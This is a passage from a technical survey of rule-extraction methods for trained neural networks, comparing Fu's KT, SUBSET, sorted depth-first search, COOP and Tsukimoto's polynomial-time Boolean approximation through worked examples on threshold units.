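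KT also saves some arithmetic. If P1 alone is enough to switch the unit on, then P1 with any other positive attribute is enough too, so EXPLORE-POS can accept the larger sets without calculating their sums.

The limit $k$ on the number of conditions is the shortcut that can lose valid rules. Both procedures drop any set with more than $k$ conditions. Because NEGATE-NEG starts from sets of positive attributes, its limit covers the positive and the "not" conditions together. The limit also allows EXPLORE-POS to make a further check. For a set with $m$ positive attributes, it adds the weights of the $k - m$ strongest other positive attributes that do not conflict with the set, and drops the set if the output still does not rise above β.

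With $k = 2$, for instance, the example unit can gain at most 5 from one more attribute. A set that starts with $x_3$ can reach only 8, and one that starts with $x_4$ only 7, so EXPLORE-POS abandons both immediately. The check loses no rules that the limit allows, since no permitted addition could make those sets sufficient.

### Disconfirming rules

To find rules that guarantee a unit is off, KT swaps the roles of positive and negative attributes. EXPLORE-NEG searches for sets of negative attributes that would keep the output below α if every positive attribute were off. NEGATE-POS then adds conditions requiring positive attributes to be off, until the output stays below α even when all unmentioned positive attributes are on and all unmentioned negative ones are off.

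In the example unit, $x_5$ passes the first stage, and so does the empty set, because the sum is 0 when all the positive attributes are off. NEGATE-POS must start from the empty set as well, or it would miss every rule that does not mention $x_5$. The unit's highest possible sum is 14, reached when $x_1$ to $x_4$ are on and $x_5$ is off. A disconfirming rule must lower this sum by more than 5.5 to bring it below the bias. No single condition lowers it that much, but eight of the ten possible pairs do.

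| If-part of the rule | Reduction | Highest sum still possible |
|---|---|---|
| not $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | 9 | 5 |
| not $x_1$ and not $x_3$ | 8 | 6 |
| not $x_1$ and $x_5$ | 8 | 6 |
| not $x_1$ and not $x_4$ | 7 | 7 |
| not $x_2$ and not $x_3$ | 7 | 7 |
| not $x_2$ and $x_5$ | 7 | 7 |
| not $x_2$ and not $x_4$ | 6 | 8 |
| not $x_3$ and $x_5$ | 6 | 8 |

The two pairs that fail are "not $x_3$ and not $x_4$" and "not $x_4$ and $x_5$", which each lower the sum by only 5. No rule with three or more conditions is minimal, because any three of the five conditions include one of the eight pairs that work. Together, the eight rules cover all 24 patterns that leave the unit off.

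The unit has twice as many disconfirming rules as confirming ones because the two lists count different sets of changes. A disconfirming rule is a smallest set of changes that lowers the sum by more than 5.5. A confirming rule lists the conditions that remain after a largest set of changes that still leaves the unit on. There are four such sets: turning off $x_1$, turning off $x_2$, turning off both $x_3$ and $x_4$, and turning off $x_4$ while turning on $x_5$. For example, turning off $x_1$ leaves the confirming rule "$x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$ and not $x_5$".

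The difference can be much larger. The unit with 20 inputs of weight 1 and a bias of 19.5 has one confirming rule with 20 conditions but 20 disconfirming rules with one condition each, because any input that is off keeps the unit off.

### What the limit on conditions costs and saves

If both lists are complete, every input pattern of a threshold unit satisfies a rule in one of them. A limit on the number of conditions can break this guarantee, because it removes the longer rules first and one list may have longer rules than the other. With $k = 3$, KT finds all eight disconfirming rules for the example unit but only two of the confirming ones. The patterns 10110 and 01110 then satisfy no rule, although the unit is on for both. With $k = 2$, KT finds no confirming rules and leaves all eight "on" patterns undecided. An expert system that treats a missing answer as "no" would misclassify all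 these patterns.

With a limit of five conditions per rule, KT returns no rules for the unit with 20 inputs of weight 1 and a bias of 10.5, because its confirming rules need 11 conditions and its disconfirming rules need 10.

Fu (1994), in *Rule generation from neural networks*, reports a formal proof that the method is sound. Soundness ordinarily means that every rule a method derives is correct. A sound method can still miss correct rules when its search is limited.

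The limit is also what makes the search manageable. The 1991 summary of Fu's Knowledgetron states that he showed the algorithm's tractability analytically, and a simple count indicates why a limited search is tractable. A unit with $n$ inputs has

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}$$

sets of at most $k$ conditions. If $k$ stays the same while $n$ grows, this number increases only polynomially, roughly as $n^k$. With 127 inputs and $k = 5$, there are about 265 million sets instead of $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. KT would normally examine far fewer, since it also prunes the search and removes small weights beforehand.

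The count assumes that a fixed $k$ remains large enough as units gain more inputs. This is reasonable for a unit with a few dominant weights, but not for one that adds up many weak signals. The limit $k$ applies to each unit separately, so when KT later replaces hidden units with the conditions of their own rules, a rule can grow to $k^d$ conditions in a network with $d$ layers of units, or 125 if $k = 5$ and $d = 3$. Fu considered this more than adequate in practice, but it doesn't help a single unit that needs 11 conditions at once.

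KT's second mode narrows the search further by looking for rules that apply to one case. It considers only conditions that hold in that case and, in the hidden layer, only units that the case switches on. For the pattern 10110 in the example unit, the possible conditions are $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_4$ and "not $x_5$", and the only minimal rule requires all four. Fu uses this mode to supplement the general search.

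### Wind shear, mushrooms and noisy data

The abstract of Fu's 1991 conference paper reports that KT succeeded in its test on wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. In the patent, Fu adds that KT efficiently produced a small set of rules whose predictions almost always matched the network's, with a "nearly 100% mutual coincidence rate". Fu does not state the number of rules or test cases there, or describe the network. The agreement rate also does not show how often the rules or the network detected wind shear correctly.

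By the patent's general standard, the rules are equivalent to the network if they give the same conclusions for at least 95% of a random sample that covers a tenth of all possible situations. Fu prefers a stricter standard, which requires them to agree on at least 95% of all possible combinations of inputs.

He gives more detail on a public dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, where the task is to tell edible ones from poisonous ones. The network had 127 inputs, one for each possible value of 22 features, 63 hidden units and two output units. Fu trained it on 1,000 cases, and KT extracted 233 rules. The rules correctly classified all the training cases and 996 of another 1,000. He counted any case that matched no rule as an error.

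The rules were more accurate than the network on the new cases, which surprised Fu, so KT did not reproduce the network exactly. Fu suggested that the extraction had separated useful knowledge from noise spread through the network, but he did not test this. Only 67 of the 233 rules matched any training case. Fu argued that the training cases statistically implied the other 166, which could apply to mushrooms outside the training data.

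Fu also applied KT to genetics, where it identified five genes related to diabetes in mice from 62 genetic locations. On a small artificial problem, it found the four rules for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. No single threshold unit can compute this function, so KT had to combine rules from more than one layer.

The 1994 paper compares the network's rules with rules from decision trees, which are learned directly from data. Fu reports that the network's rules performed better in noisy conditions, but the abstract gives no figures and does not identify the data or the level of noise. The comparison also covers two complete ways of learning rules, so it does not test the extraction step separately. In his patent, Fu had already listed better handling of noisy data as an advantage of neural networks over programs that learn rules directly. If the network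 handled the noise better, that could explain the whole difference, and another way of extracting its rules might have done equally well.

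## Limiting the search: caps, weight ordering and branch-and-bound

KT keeps its subset search manageable by limiting the length of a rule. A program can also limit the number of rules it looks for, or consider only combinations of conditions that occur in the training data. All these limits save time but miss some of the rules. A search can also save time without missing any rules by taking the weights in order of size.

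### Capping the number of conditions

Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule. They started from ordinary networks whose hidden units had no names, so they wrote rules that led directly from inputs to outputs. Towell and Shavlik report that even with the cap, one of their network's 23 outputs produced more than 400 rules. If the other outputs were similar, the full list would have had more than 9,000.

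A cap limits the length of each rule, but there can still be a great many short rules. A unit connected to all 228 inputs of Towell and Shavlik's promoter network has

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{228}{i} = 111{,}633{,}608$$

sets of at most four conditions. About 110 million of these have exactly four. With equal weights of 1 and a bias of 3.5, every one of the 110 million would be a minimal rule.

Excluding impossible combinations hardly reduces the number. The 228 inputs represent 57 positions in a DNA sequence, and no sequence can have two different bases at the same position. Even if all the weights were positive, so that every condition required a base to be present, removing the impossible combinations would still leave about 103 million.

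A cap can also be too low for the unit, as a cap of three conditions is for the example unit. Towell and Shavlik objected that a cap that balances the number of rules against their accuracy well on one problem may do so poorly on another. They considered problems that clearly need long rules a more serious difficulty. From the starting rules for one of their DNA problems, they estimated that the lowest safe cap could require searching more than 100,000 sets. The estimate may come from one of their starting rules for promoters, which has 17 conditions, each requiring a particular base at a particular position, and therefore 131,072 subsets of conditions.

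For a single unit, however, one can calculate a safe cap from the weights. In its converted form, the example unit has weights 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 and a threshold of 11.5. The four lightest weights add up to 12, so any four conditions are enough to exceed the threshold. A rule with more than four conditions is therefore not minimal, because it would still hold if one were dropped, so a cap of four excludes no minimal rules. In general, if the $j$ lightest weights add up to no more than the threshold but the $j+1$ lightest exceed it, a cap of $j+1$ is safe.

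This avoids having to guess one cap for every problem, but the safe cap may be too high to help. The unit with 20 equal weights that needs 11 of its inputs has a safe cap of 11, which still allows all 167,960 rules. Small weights also raise the safe cap, because many of them can add up to less than the threshold.

### Using only combinations from the training data

According to *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, Saito and Nakano also limited the number of positive and negative conditions in a rule and used only conditions that were present in the training set. When applied to whole combinations, the second restriction limits the search to sets whose conditions are all satisfied by at least one training case.

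The restriction does little for the short sets that a cap of four allows, but it would remove nearly all the long ones. Four given positions in a DNA sequence can hold 256 combinations of bases. Towell and Shavlik had 106 example sequences for the promoter problem, so their data could contain at most 106 of these combinations, or 41%. Eight positions can hold 65,536 combinations, of which the data could contain at most 0.16%.

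It also removes rules about unfamiliar inputs, such as the 166 rules from Fu's mushroom network that matched no training case. A user may not need such rules if new cases closely resemble the training cases, but without them the user can't tell from the list what the network will do with a new combination of features.

### SUBSET's limit on the number of rules

Towell and Shavlik chose to limit the number of rules instead of their length. Like KT, their SUBSET program starts with sets of positively weighted inputs. But where KT adds "not" conditions to each set, SUBSET looks for combinations of negatively weighted inputs that would switch the unit off again. Its procedure for each hidden or output unit has four steps, with limits written here as $L_P$ and $L_N$:

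1. Find up to $L_P$ sets of positively weighted inputs whose weights add up to more than the bias.
2. For each such set $P$, find up to $L_N$ minimal sets of negatively weighted inputs that would cancel it. A set cancels $P$ if its weights add up, ignoring their signs, to more than the amount by which $P$ exceeds the bias.
3. Introduce a new term $Z$, used only for this $P$, and write the rule "if $N$, then $Z$" for each cancelling set $N$.
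4. Write the rule "if $P$ and not $Z$, then the unit is on".

The term $Z$ means that something has cancelled $P$. In the example unit, six sets of positive inputs exceed the bias of 8.5, and only $x_5$, with its weight of −3, can cancel any of them.

| Positive set | Amount above the bias | Cancelled by | Resulting if-part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0.5 | $x_5$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$ |
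| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 3.5 | nothing | $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ |
| $x_1, x_2, x_4$ | 2.5 | $x_5$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_4$ and not $x_5$ |
| $x_1, x_3, x_4$ | 1.5 | $x_5$ | $x_1$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$ and not $x_5$ |
| $x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 0.5 | $x_5$ | $x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$ and not $x_5$ |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 5.5 | nothing | $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$ |

These are the same six rules that KT finds, including the two subsumed ones.

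Towell and Shavlik's specification requires the cancelling sets to be minimal, but does not require this of the positive sets. Keeping only the minimal positive sets would lose the rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$", as it would in KT. No rule would then cover the pattern 11101 or 11111, although the unit is on for both.

The extra term $Z$ is more useful when it takes several inputs to cancel a set. Suppose that a positive set exceeds the bias by 3 and that the unit also has three inputs with weight −2. Any two of these inputs can switch the unit off, but one alone cannot. SUBSET produces a rule for each of the three cancelling pairs, plus a rule that the unit is on if the positive set holds and $Z$ does not. Without $Z$, the unit needs three rules, each requiring a different two of the three inputs to be off.

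The procedure writes at most $L_P(1 + L_N)$ rules per unit. For example, the maximum is 120 when $L_P = 20$ and $L_N = 5$. Towell and Shavlik set their limits to give lists of a reasonable size, about 300 rules for each of their two DNA problems. They noted that reproducing a network more accurately generally takes many more rules.

If $L_P$ is too low, SUBSET misses rules, so some patterns that switch the unit on satisfy none of the rules it finds. If $L_N$ is too low, it can produce false rules. Suppose the example unit had a sixth input, also with weight −3. Either $x_5$ or $x_6$ could then cancel $x_1, x_2$. With $L_N = 1$, SUBSET might find only $x_5$ and write a rule equivalent to "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$", which is wrong whenever $x_6$ is on.

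This problem is worst for units with many small negative weights. If a positive set exceeds the bias by 4.5 and there are 20 inputs with weights of −1, any five of them can cancel it, which makes 15,504 minimal cancelling sets. A program that stops after finding 100 of them leaves most of the exceptions out of its rules. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that extracted rules can wrongly switch a unit on as well as miss cases, and attributed such errors mainly to the combined effect of small weights that appear in no rule. When a program reaches the limit, it could keep its rule valid by requiring every negatively weighted input to be off, but the rule would then cover fewer cases.

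SUBSET finds both kinds of set by branch-and-bound, which builds a set by deciding on one element at a time. At each step, the search calculates the highest total that any continuation could reach and drops the branch if that total is too low. Towell and Shavlik's specification does not give the order in which SUBSET considers the inputs. Such a search can find every rule whatever the order, but the order determines whether it has to clean up its results afterwards.

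### Searching from the heaviest weight down

The depth-first search that Marques-Silva and colleagues proposed in 2020 uses this kind of bound and considers conditions in a fixed order, from heaviest to lightest. It records a rule, which is always minimal, as soon as the total exceeds the threshold, and abandons a branch when the remaining weights would not be enough to exceed it.

The search also finds every minimal rule. For each one, there is a branch that includes the rule's conditions and leaves out all the others. The total on this branch cannot exceed the threshold until the rule's last condition is included, because no smaller part of a minimal rule is sufficient, so the search doesn't stop too soon. It doesn't abandon the branch either, because the rest of the rule is still among the remaining conditions and would bring the total above the threshold.

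Every partial choice of conditions that the search keeps leads to at least one rule, because adding the remaining conditions one by one would eventually bring the total above the threshold. Reaching a rule takes at most one step per input, so for a unit with $n$ inputs and $K$ minimal rules, the search keeps at most $nK$ partial choices. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe the delay between consecutive rules as log-linear (proportional to $n \log n$) because they include the initial sorting in the time before the first rule.

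For the example unit, the sorted search tests 22 partial choices and keeps 14 of them. Breadth-first search tests 31 sets, so the saving is small with five inputs, but it can be much larger with more. If a unit with 228 inputs has 1,000 minimal rules, the sorted search keeps at most 228,000 partial choices, while a search through every subset would test about $4 \times 10^{68}$.

In 1991, Towell and Shavlik wrote that the number of combinations made an exhaustive version of SUBSET impossible to implement. That is true of a search that tests every subset, but other searches can list all of a unit's minimal rules if there are few of them, even when the unit has hundreds of inputs. Methods that could have helped already existed. Marques-Silva and colleagues cite papers from 1980 and 1988 for the result that a program can list the solutions of a knapsack constraint, which limits a sum of weights,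 with a delay between solutions that grows as the square of the number of variables.

Only the proof that the recorded rules are minimal depends on the order of the weights, because it relies on the last condition being the lightest. In any other order, the search would still find every minimal rule and have no wasted branches, but it could also record longer rules. If it took the example unit's conditions in the order $x_4$, $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_3$, "not $x_5$", the first four would bring the total to 2, 6, 11 and 14, and the search would record all four as a rule. The condition $x_4$ is unnecessary, because the other three already total 12.

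The same search can list the rules that guarantee a unit is off. The example unit's highest sum must fall by more than 5.5, so running the search on the same five weights with that threshold gives the eight disconfirming rules.

Marques-Silva and colleagues also extended the method to inputs that can take values between two limits. This is useful for a unit that receives signals from partly active hidden units, which a threshold unit would count in full. Suppose $x_2$ is 0.8 instead of 1, while $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are true and $x_5$ is false. The condition on $x_2$ becomes "$x_2$ is at least 0.8", and its weight falls from 4 to 3.2. The conditions on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ now add up to 11.2, below the threshold of 11.5, so they no longer form a rule. The search returns four rules for this case, each with four conditions. As before, these rules explain one decision, and a different value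 of $x_2$ would give different rules.

### Other ways of ordering the search

Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya had already used sorting in 1999, in their COMBO algorithm. COMBO arranges combinations of inputs in a tree and sorts each level by the lowest sum that each combination guarantees. Once one combination in a level fails, all the later ones in that level fail too. This description comes from *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, in which Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger develop a related method.

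The example unit has ten sets of three conditions. In sorted order, their totals start 12, 12, 11, so a program can stop at the third. But it has to build all ten sets and calculate their totals before it can sort them. With 20 inputs, there would be 184,756 sets of ten. Bader and colleagues criticised COMBO because it may build and sort an exponential number of sets that it could have skipped.

Their own method, COOP, instead sorts the inputs and builds its tree only as needed, adding heavier inputs before lighter ones. Once a set is sufficient, COOP does not extend it, since any longer set would be redundant. If a set and all its extensions fail, COOP skips the alternatives that replace the last input with a lighter one, since these must fail too.

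Bader and colleagues illustrate COOP with a unit that has weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 4. Its inputs are either +1 or −1, so an input that is off subtracts its weight. If the inputs with weights 5 and 3 are on, the sum is at least 5 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 5, which is above the threshold. The inputs with weights 5, 2 and 1 also guarantee a sum of at least 5. These are the unit's only two minimal sufficient sets, and COOP finds them after visiting nine of the 16 possible sets.

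Three of those nine visits are to sets that begin with the input of weight 3. COOP establishes that this branch contains no rule only after trying the inputs of weights 3, 2 and 1 together. Marques-Silva and colleagues' test would reject the branch at the start, because with the heaviest input off, the sum can be at most 3 + 2 + 1 − 5 = 1, which is below the threshold.

Bader and colleagues tested COOP on randomly generated units with up to 20 inputs. It visited only a small fraction of the sets, but the number of visits per rule appeared to rise as they added inputs. A second version calculated in advance how large the guaranteed sum had to be before a branch was worth entering, and looked for equivalent branches. Its visits per rule levelled off at about four. Marques-Silva and colleagues' search keeps 14 partial choices for the example unit's four rules, or 3.5 per rule. Both ratios are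 well below the worst case of one visit per input for each rule, because neighbouring rules share most of their path. Bader and colleagues called their experiments preliminary, and the weights of a trained unit may be distributed quite differently from random ones.

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, partially ordered a network's input vectors (complete patterns of input values), leaving some pairs unranked. For a single unit, the signs of the weights are enough to give such an ordering, because changing an input in the direction its weight favours can never switch the unit off. The example unit is on for 11000, so it must also be on for 11010, 11100 and 11110, and a program need not test these three. The signs alone do not rank 11000 against 01110, because each has a favoured input value that the other lacks.

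Garcez and colleagues used their ordering to skip patterns while extracting rules from the network as a whole. They showed that the method is sound and complete for a restricted class of networks that they call regular, meaning that it finds all the correct rules and no false ones. Other networks always contain regular parts, so the method extracts rules from each regular part and combines them in a way that keeps the result sound. Garcez and colleagues do not claim that the result is complete for these networks.

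Ordering patterns can help where there is no single set of weights to add up, as in a network with several layers. But for a single unit, it cannot replace the quick test of the remaining weights.

### Stopping before the list is complete

A cap on the number of conditions works well with the sorted search. Like KT, the search can abandon a branch if adding the heaviest conditions the cap still allows would not complete a rule. In the sorted search, these are the next conditions in the order. If they do complete a rule, the branch contains a rule within the cap, so there are still no wasted branches.

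With a cap of three, the example unit's search can skip every set without $x_1$, because the next three weights, 4, 3 and 3, add up to only 10. It can also skip every set with $x_1$ but not $x_2$, because those total at most 11. It finds the two rules with three conditions and stops. For a unit with 228 inputs and a cap of four, the time now depends on how many short rules the unit has, so a program doesn't need to test 112 million sets unless most of them are rules.

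Stopping after a fixed number of rules, as SUBSET does, is just as easy, but the rules found first are not a representative sample. The sorted search lists every rule that contains the heaviest condition before any rule without it. If it stops after three rules for the example unit, it misses the only rule without $x_1$, so none of the three covers the pattern 01110.

Stopping early loses more coverage when the weights are equal. The unit that needs 11 of its 20 inputs is on for 431,910 patterns, and each of its minimal rules covers 512 of them. The first 300 rules that the sorted search finds all require the same seven inputs to be on. Only 8,192 patterns meet that requirement, so together the 300 rules cover less than 2% of the patterns that switch the unit on. If they did not overlap, 300 rules would cover 153,600 patterns, or 36%.

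When a complete list is too long to read, a program can still summarise it. Marques-Silva and colleagues counted how often each feature appeared in the minimal explanations of a decision, assuming that frequent features are more relevant. On two public datasets, they compared the most frequent features with those chosen by Anchor and SHAP, two programs that explain individual decisions without the same guarantee of correctness. The choices usually overlapped, but in more than 2,000 cases Anchor's explanation contained none of the most frequent features. The researchers took this as a sign that such explanations might be less trustworthy.

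Frequency is only a rough measure of importance. In the example unit, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and "not $x_5$" each appear in three of the four minimal rules, although $x_1$ has a weight of 5 and $x_3$ has a weight of 3.

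## Tsukimoto's polynomial-time Boolean approximation

When the full list of a unit's rules is too long, one alternative is to find a simpler Boolean function that approximates the unit as closely as possible. Hiroshi Tsukimoto, a researcher at Toshiba, observed in *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks* (1997) that finding such an approximation takes exponential time, and presented a polynomial-time algorithm for it. The journal version, *Extracting rules from trained neural networks* (2000), repeats the claim. His patent *Method, apparatus and storage medium configured to analyze predictive accuracy*, filed in 1998, explains the procedure step by step.

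### The nearest Boolean function

A unit with $n$ true-or-false inputs has $2^n$ input patterns, which one can picture as the corners of a cube in $n$ dimensions. With two inputs they are the four corners of a square. A unit assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each corner, and a Boolean function assigns either 0 or 1. Both are lists of $2^n$ numbers, so Tsukimoto treats them as vectors and measures the distance between them in the ordinary geometric way. If $f_i$ is the unit's output at corner $i$ and $g_i$ is the value of the Boolean function there, the quantity to minimise is

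$$\sum_i (f_i - g_i)^2$$

Each corner contributes its own square to the sum, so one can choose each $g_i$ separately. The best choice is 1 if the output is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At exactly 0.5, both choices are equally good.

*Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Neural Networks* (Tsukimoto and Morita, 2002) gives a small example of such a vector. The function $0.2xy + 0.3x + 0.2y + 0.1$ equals 0.8 when both inputs are on, 0.4 when only $x$ is on, 0.3 when only $y$ is on, and 0.1 when neither is. Only the first value reaches 0.5, so the nearest Boolean function is "$x$ and $y$", at a squared distance of 0.30, compared with 0.50 for "$x$" alone.

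This example is a multilinear function, a polynomial in which no input is raised to a power above 1. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, every function on the corners has a multilinear form, including the output of a sigmoid unit. Tsukimoto had already used the same geometry in *数値データからの論理命題の発見* ("Discovery of logical propositions from numerical data", 1993) to approximate functions obtained by regression, the fitting of a formula to data.

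A sigmoid unit outputs at least 0.5 exactly when its weighted sum is at least the bias, so the nearest Boolean function is the threshold unit that subset search starts from. For the example unit, this function is on for the same eight patterns as before. About four-fifths of the squared distance between the unit and this function comes from the five patterns with sums of 8 or 9, where the unit outputs 0.38 or 0.62.

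Calculating the approximation corner by corner takes $2^n$ evaluations of the unit. A unit with 16 inputs has 65,536 corners, which is manageable, but one with 34 has more than 17 billion. The result is a table of zeros and ones, which a program still has to turn into rules.

### Testing a conjunction from the weights

Tsukimoto's method builds the rules without building the table. He calls each conjunction a term, and a term belongs to the approximation if the unit's output is at least 0.5 at every corner that satisfies the term's conditions. For example, with two inputs, the term "$x$" is satisfied at the corners "$x$ and $y$" and "$x$ and not $y$", so it belongs only if the output is at least 0.5 at both.

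A conjunction with few conditions covers a great many corners, but one of them always has the lowest output. The sigmoid rises with the weighted sum, so its lowest output comes at the corner with the lowest sum. This is the worst case of subset search, with the unmentioned positive inputs off and the unmentioned negative ones on. If $W$ is the sum there, the conjunction belongs to the approximation exactly when

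$$S(W - \theta) \;\geq\; 0.5$$

where $S$ is the sigmoid. Since $S(u)$ is at least 0.5 when $u$ is at least 0, a program can leave out the sigmoid and check only that $W$ reaches the bias $\theta$.

One unit in the patent has weights of 2.51 and −4.80 on inputs $x$ and $y$ and a bias of 0.83. (Tsukimoto adds the bias, so he writes it as −0.83.) Its outputs are 0.04 with both inputs on, 0.84 with only $x$ on, 0.004 with only $y$ on, and 0.30 with neither. Rounding them gives "$x$ and not $y$". The shortcut gets the same rule from the weights. With $x$ on, the weighted sum can be as low as 2.51 − 4.80 = −2.29, and with $y$ off it can be as low as 0. Both are below the bias, so neither condition is enough by itself. With $x$ on and $y$ off, the sum is 2.51, which is above the bias.

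The condition can differ from the test in subset search only when the sum exactly equals the bias, since subset search requires the sum to exceed the bias. The patent is inconsistent about this case, using "at least 0.5" when it defines the nearest function and "more than 0.5" when it tests a term. The same test appears in AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025), which describes a program that sorts a unit's weights and searches for all subsets "with a sum above the negative of the bias". The bias is negated because TELL, like Tsukimoto, adds it.

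Tsukimoto's method thus produces the same rules as subset search from a different starting point. Towell and Shavlik assume that every unit is nearly on or nearly off, whereas Tsukimoto doesn't assume this about the output and only looks for the closest on-or-off description, however rough. The derivation also works with functions other than the sigmoid, as long as the output only rises or only falls as the sum grows. The function can even have jumps, although the sum at which the output reaches 0.5 may differ from the sigmoid's. For a falling function, the lowest output comes at the highest sum.

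### From short conjunctions to long ones

The algorithm tests single conditions first, then pairs, and so on up to a length the user chooses. Once it has accepted $x$, it does not need to test "$x$ and $y$" or "$x$ and $z$", because $x$ already covers them. It joins the accepted conjunctions with "or".

Tsukimoto demonstrates this on a unit with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05 and a bias of 0.5. The weight of $x_1$ reaches the bias by itself, so the search sets $x_1$ aside. No pair of the other inputs reaches the bias, since the largest total is 0.4. Among the sets of three, only $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ reach it, with a total of 0.6. The unit's approximation is therefore "$x_1$, or $x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$".

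The patent then removes all four of these inputs from the search and stops, because $x_5$ alone cannot form a longer conjunction. This step loses no rule here, but it would be wrong in general. The example unit's two shortest rules, "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$" and "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$", use every input except $x_4$, so a program that removed those inputs would never find the two rules with four conditions. A program can safely remove an input that is sufficient by itself, but otherwise it should skip only conjunctions that contain an accepted one.

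### What makes the algorithm polynomial

The running time depends mainly on how many conjunctions the algorithm tests. As in Fu's KT, that number grows polynomially, roughly as $n^k$, if the maximum conjunction length $k$ is fixed. Liu and colleagues note that without a constant bound on the size of each term, the algorithm is either exponential or approximate.

Doubling the number of inputs multiplies the work by about 4 when the exponent $k$ is 2, but by about 2,000 when $k = 11$. An exact answer takes exponential time if the term length it requires grows in proportion to the number of inputs, as it does for a unit that responds when more than half of its inputs are on.

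Tsukimoto's algorithm and a subset search with a cap on the number of conditions therefore both run in polynomial time. Since the two tests are equivalent, searching the weights in sorted order would produce the same short conjunctions without testing every candidate.

Liu and colleagues point out that the user has to choose the limit, and that the algorithm may fail to extract a Boolean function if the limit is too low or take too long if it is too high. One unit they tested Tsukimoto's method on has weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and switches on when the sum reaches 1. The two largest weights total only 0.9, so a limit of two conditions produces no conjunctions. A limit of three produces the exact answer, which is four conjunctions that each combine $x_1$ and $x_2$ with one of the other inputs.

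### Whether short conjunctions are enough

Tsukimoto recommends a low limit on the length of propositions because long ones are complex and hard to understand. He suggests setting the limit in advance to a length people can grasp intuitively or fairly easily. Readability is a good reason to prefer short rules, but it doesn't show that short rules describe the unit accurately.

For the example unit, a limit of two conditions gives "never on", which is right for 24 of the 32 input patterns. A limit of three gives an approximation that is right for 30 patterns, and a limit of four gives an exact one. Accuracy rises steadily because the weights differ in size, so some combinations need fewer conditions than others to turn the unit on.

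Equal weights give no such gradual improvement. For the unit that needs 11 of its 20 inputs, every limit up to ten gives "never on", which is right for about 59% of the patterns.

The result can be much worse, even if the limit is only one condition too low. A unit with 20 inputs of weight 1 and a bias of 4.5 is on when at least five inputs are on, so it is off for only 6,196 of its 1,048,576 input patterns. With a limit of four, the algorithm still finds no rules and concludes that the unit is never on, which is right for 0.6% of the patterns, while the equally short statement "always on" would be right for 99.4%.

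The method relies on finding the Boolean function nearest to the unit, which is no longer guaranteed once conjunction length is limited. The algorithm then keeps only the short conjunctions that are valid everywhere, and these need not form the nearest function that short conjunctions can express. For the example unit, the rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$" is right for 28 of 32 patterns. It wrongly covers 11001 and 11011 and misses 10110 and 01110. It describes the unit better than "never on", but with a limit of two the algorithm rejects it because of the two patterns it wrongly covers.

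These percentages treat every input pattern as equally likely. If the inputs of the five-of-20 unit were usually off in real data, "never on" might be right most of the time. The accuracy of a short approximation therefore depends on how often each pattern occurs as well as on the weights.

### Averaging the less important inputs

The patent's method does more than limit the length of rules, which lets it accept rules like "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Tsukimoto compares small weights to noise and believes that using them all produces complicated, less accurate propositions. He therefore divides the inputs into important and unimportant ones. When the algorithm tests a conjunction, it uses the worst-case contribution of the important inputs missing from it, but the average contribution of the unimportant ones.

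Suppose that only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are important in the example unit and that each of the other inputs is on half the time. The average contribution of those three inputs is 1.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 1. The total for "$x_1$ and $x_2$" is 10, which is above the bias of 8.5, so the algorithm accepts the rule. The totals for $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ alone are 6 and 5, so it rejects both. The accepted rule has two conditions and is right for 28 patterns. However, an accepted rule no longer guarantees that the unit is on.

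To choose the important inputs, the algorithm ranks them by the absolute value of their weights. If a feature has several input units, one for each possible value, the algorithm ranks the feature by the average of their squared weights. It extracts a Boolean function using only the most important feature and measures the average squared difference between that function and the unit's output. Then it adds the next feature and repeats these steps until the error is small enough or starts to rise.

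Tsukimoto and Morita later ranked inputs differently, in a study of how to reason with what separate networks had learned, such as "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly". They used Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly a function depends on an input across all the corners, and gave every input they left out the value 0.5. The two rankings can differ. If the example unit is treated as either on or off, changing $x_1$ changes the result for 6 of the 16 settings of the other inputs, and so does changing $x_2$, although their weights are 5 and 4. The figure is 4 of 16 for $x_3$ and $x_5$, and 2 of 16 for $x_4$. Fourier coefficients thus reflect each weight's effect on the unit's output, but calculating them directly from their definition requires all $2^n$ corners, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

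### Approximating only where there are data

The patent also limits which corners the approximation has to fit. Tsukimoto argues that training cases usually cover a tiny part of the possible input patterns. For a network with 16 yes-or-no inputs, about 500 training cases cover less than 1% of the 65,536 corners. Training fits the network to these cases, but its outputs everywhere else are predictions and generally less reliable. He argues that fitting the approximation to those predictions as well makes the extracted rules less accurate.

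Before testing a conjunction, the algorithm selects the training cases that satisfy its conditions. If there are none, it rejects the conjunction. Otherwise, it finds the lowest contribution that the important inputs make in those cases, rather than in all possible cases.

In the patent's example, the training data contain the patterns 000, 100 and 110, and the unit has weights 3, 4 and 2 and a bias of 1. To test $x_1$, the algorithm selects 100 and 110, the patterns in which $x_1$ is on. The input $x_2$, which counts as important, is off in one of them, so its lowest contribution is 0. The unimportant $x_3$ is off in both, so its average contribution is also 0. The total of 3 exceeds the bias by 2, which gives an output of 0.88, and the algorithm accepts $x_1$. However, a test over all eight possible input patterns would give the same total, because none of the weights is negative.

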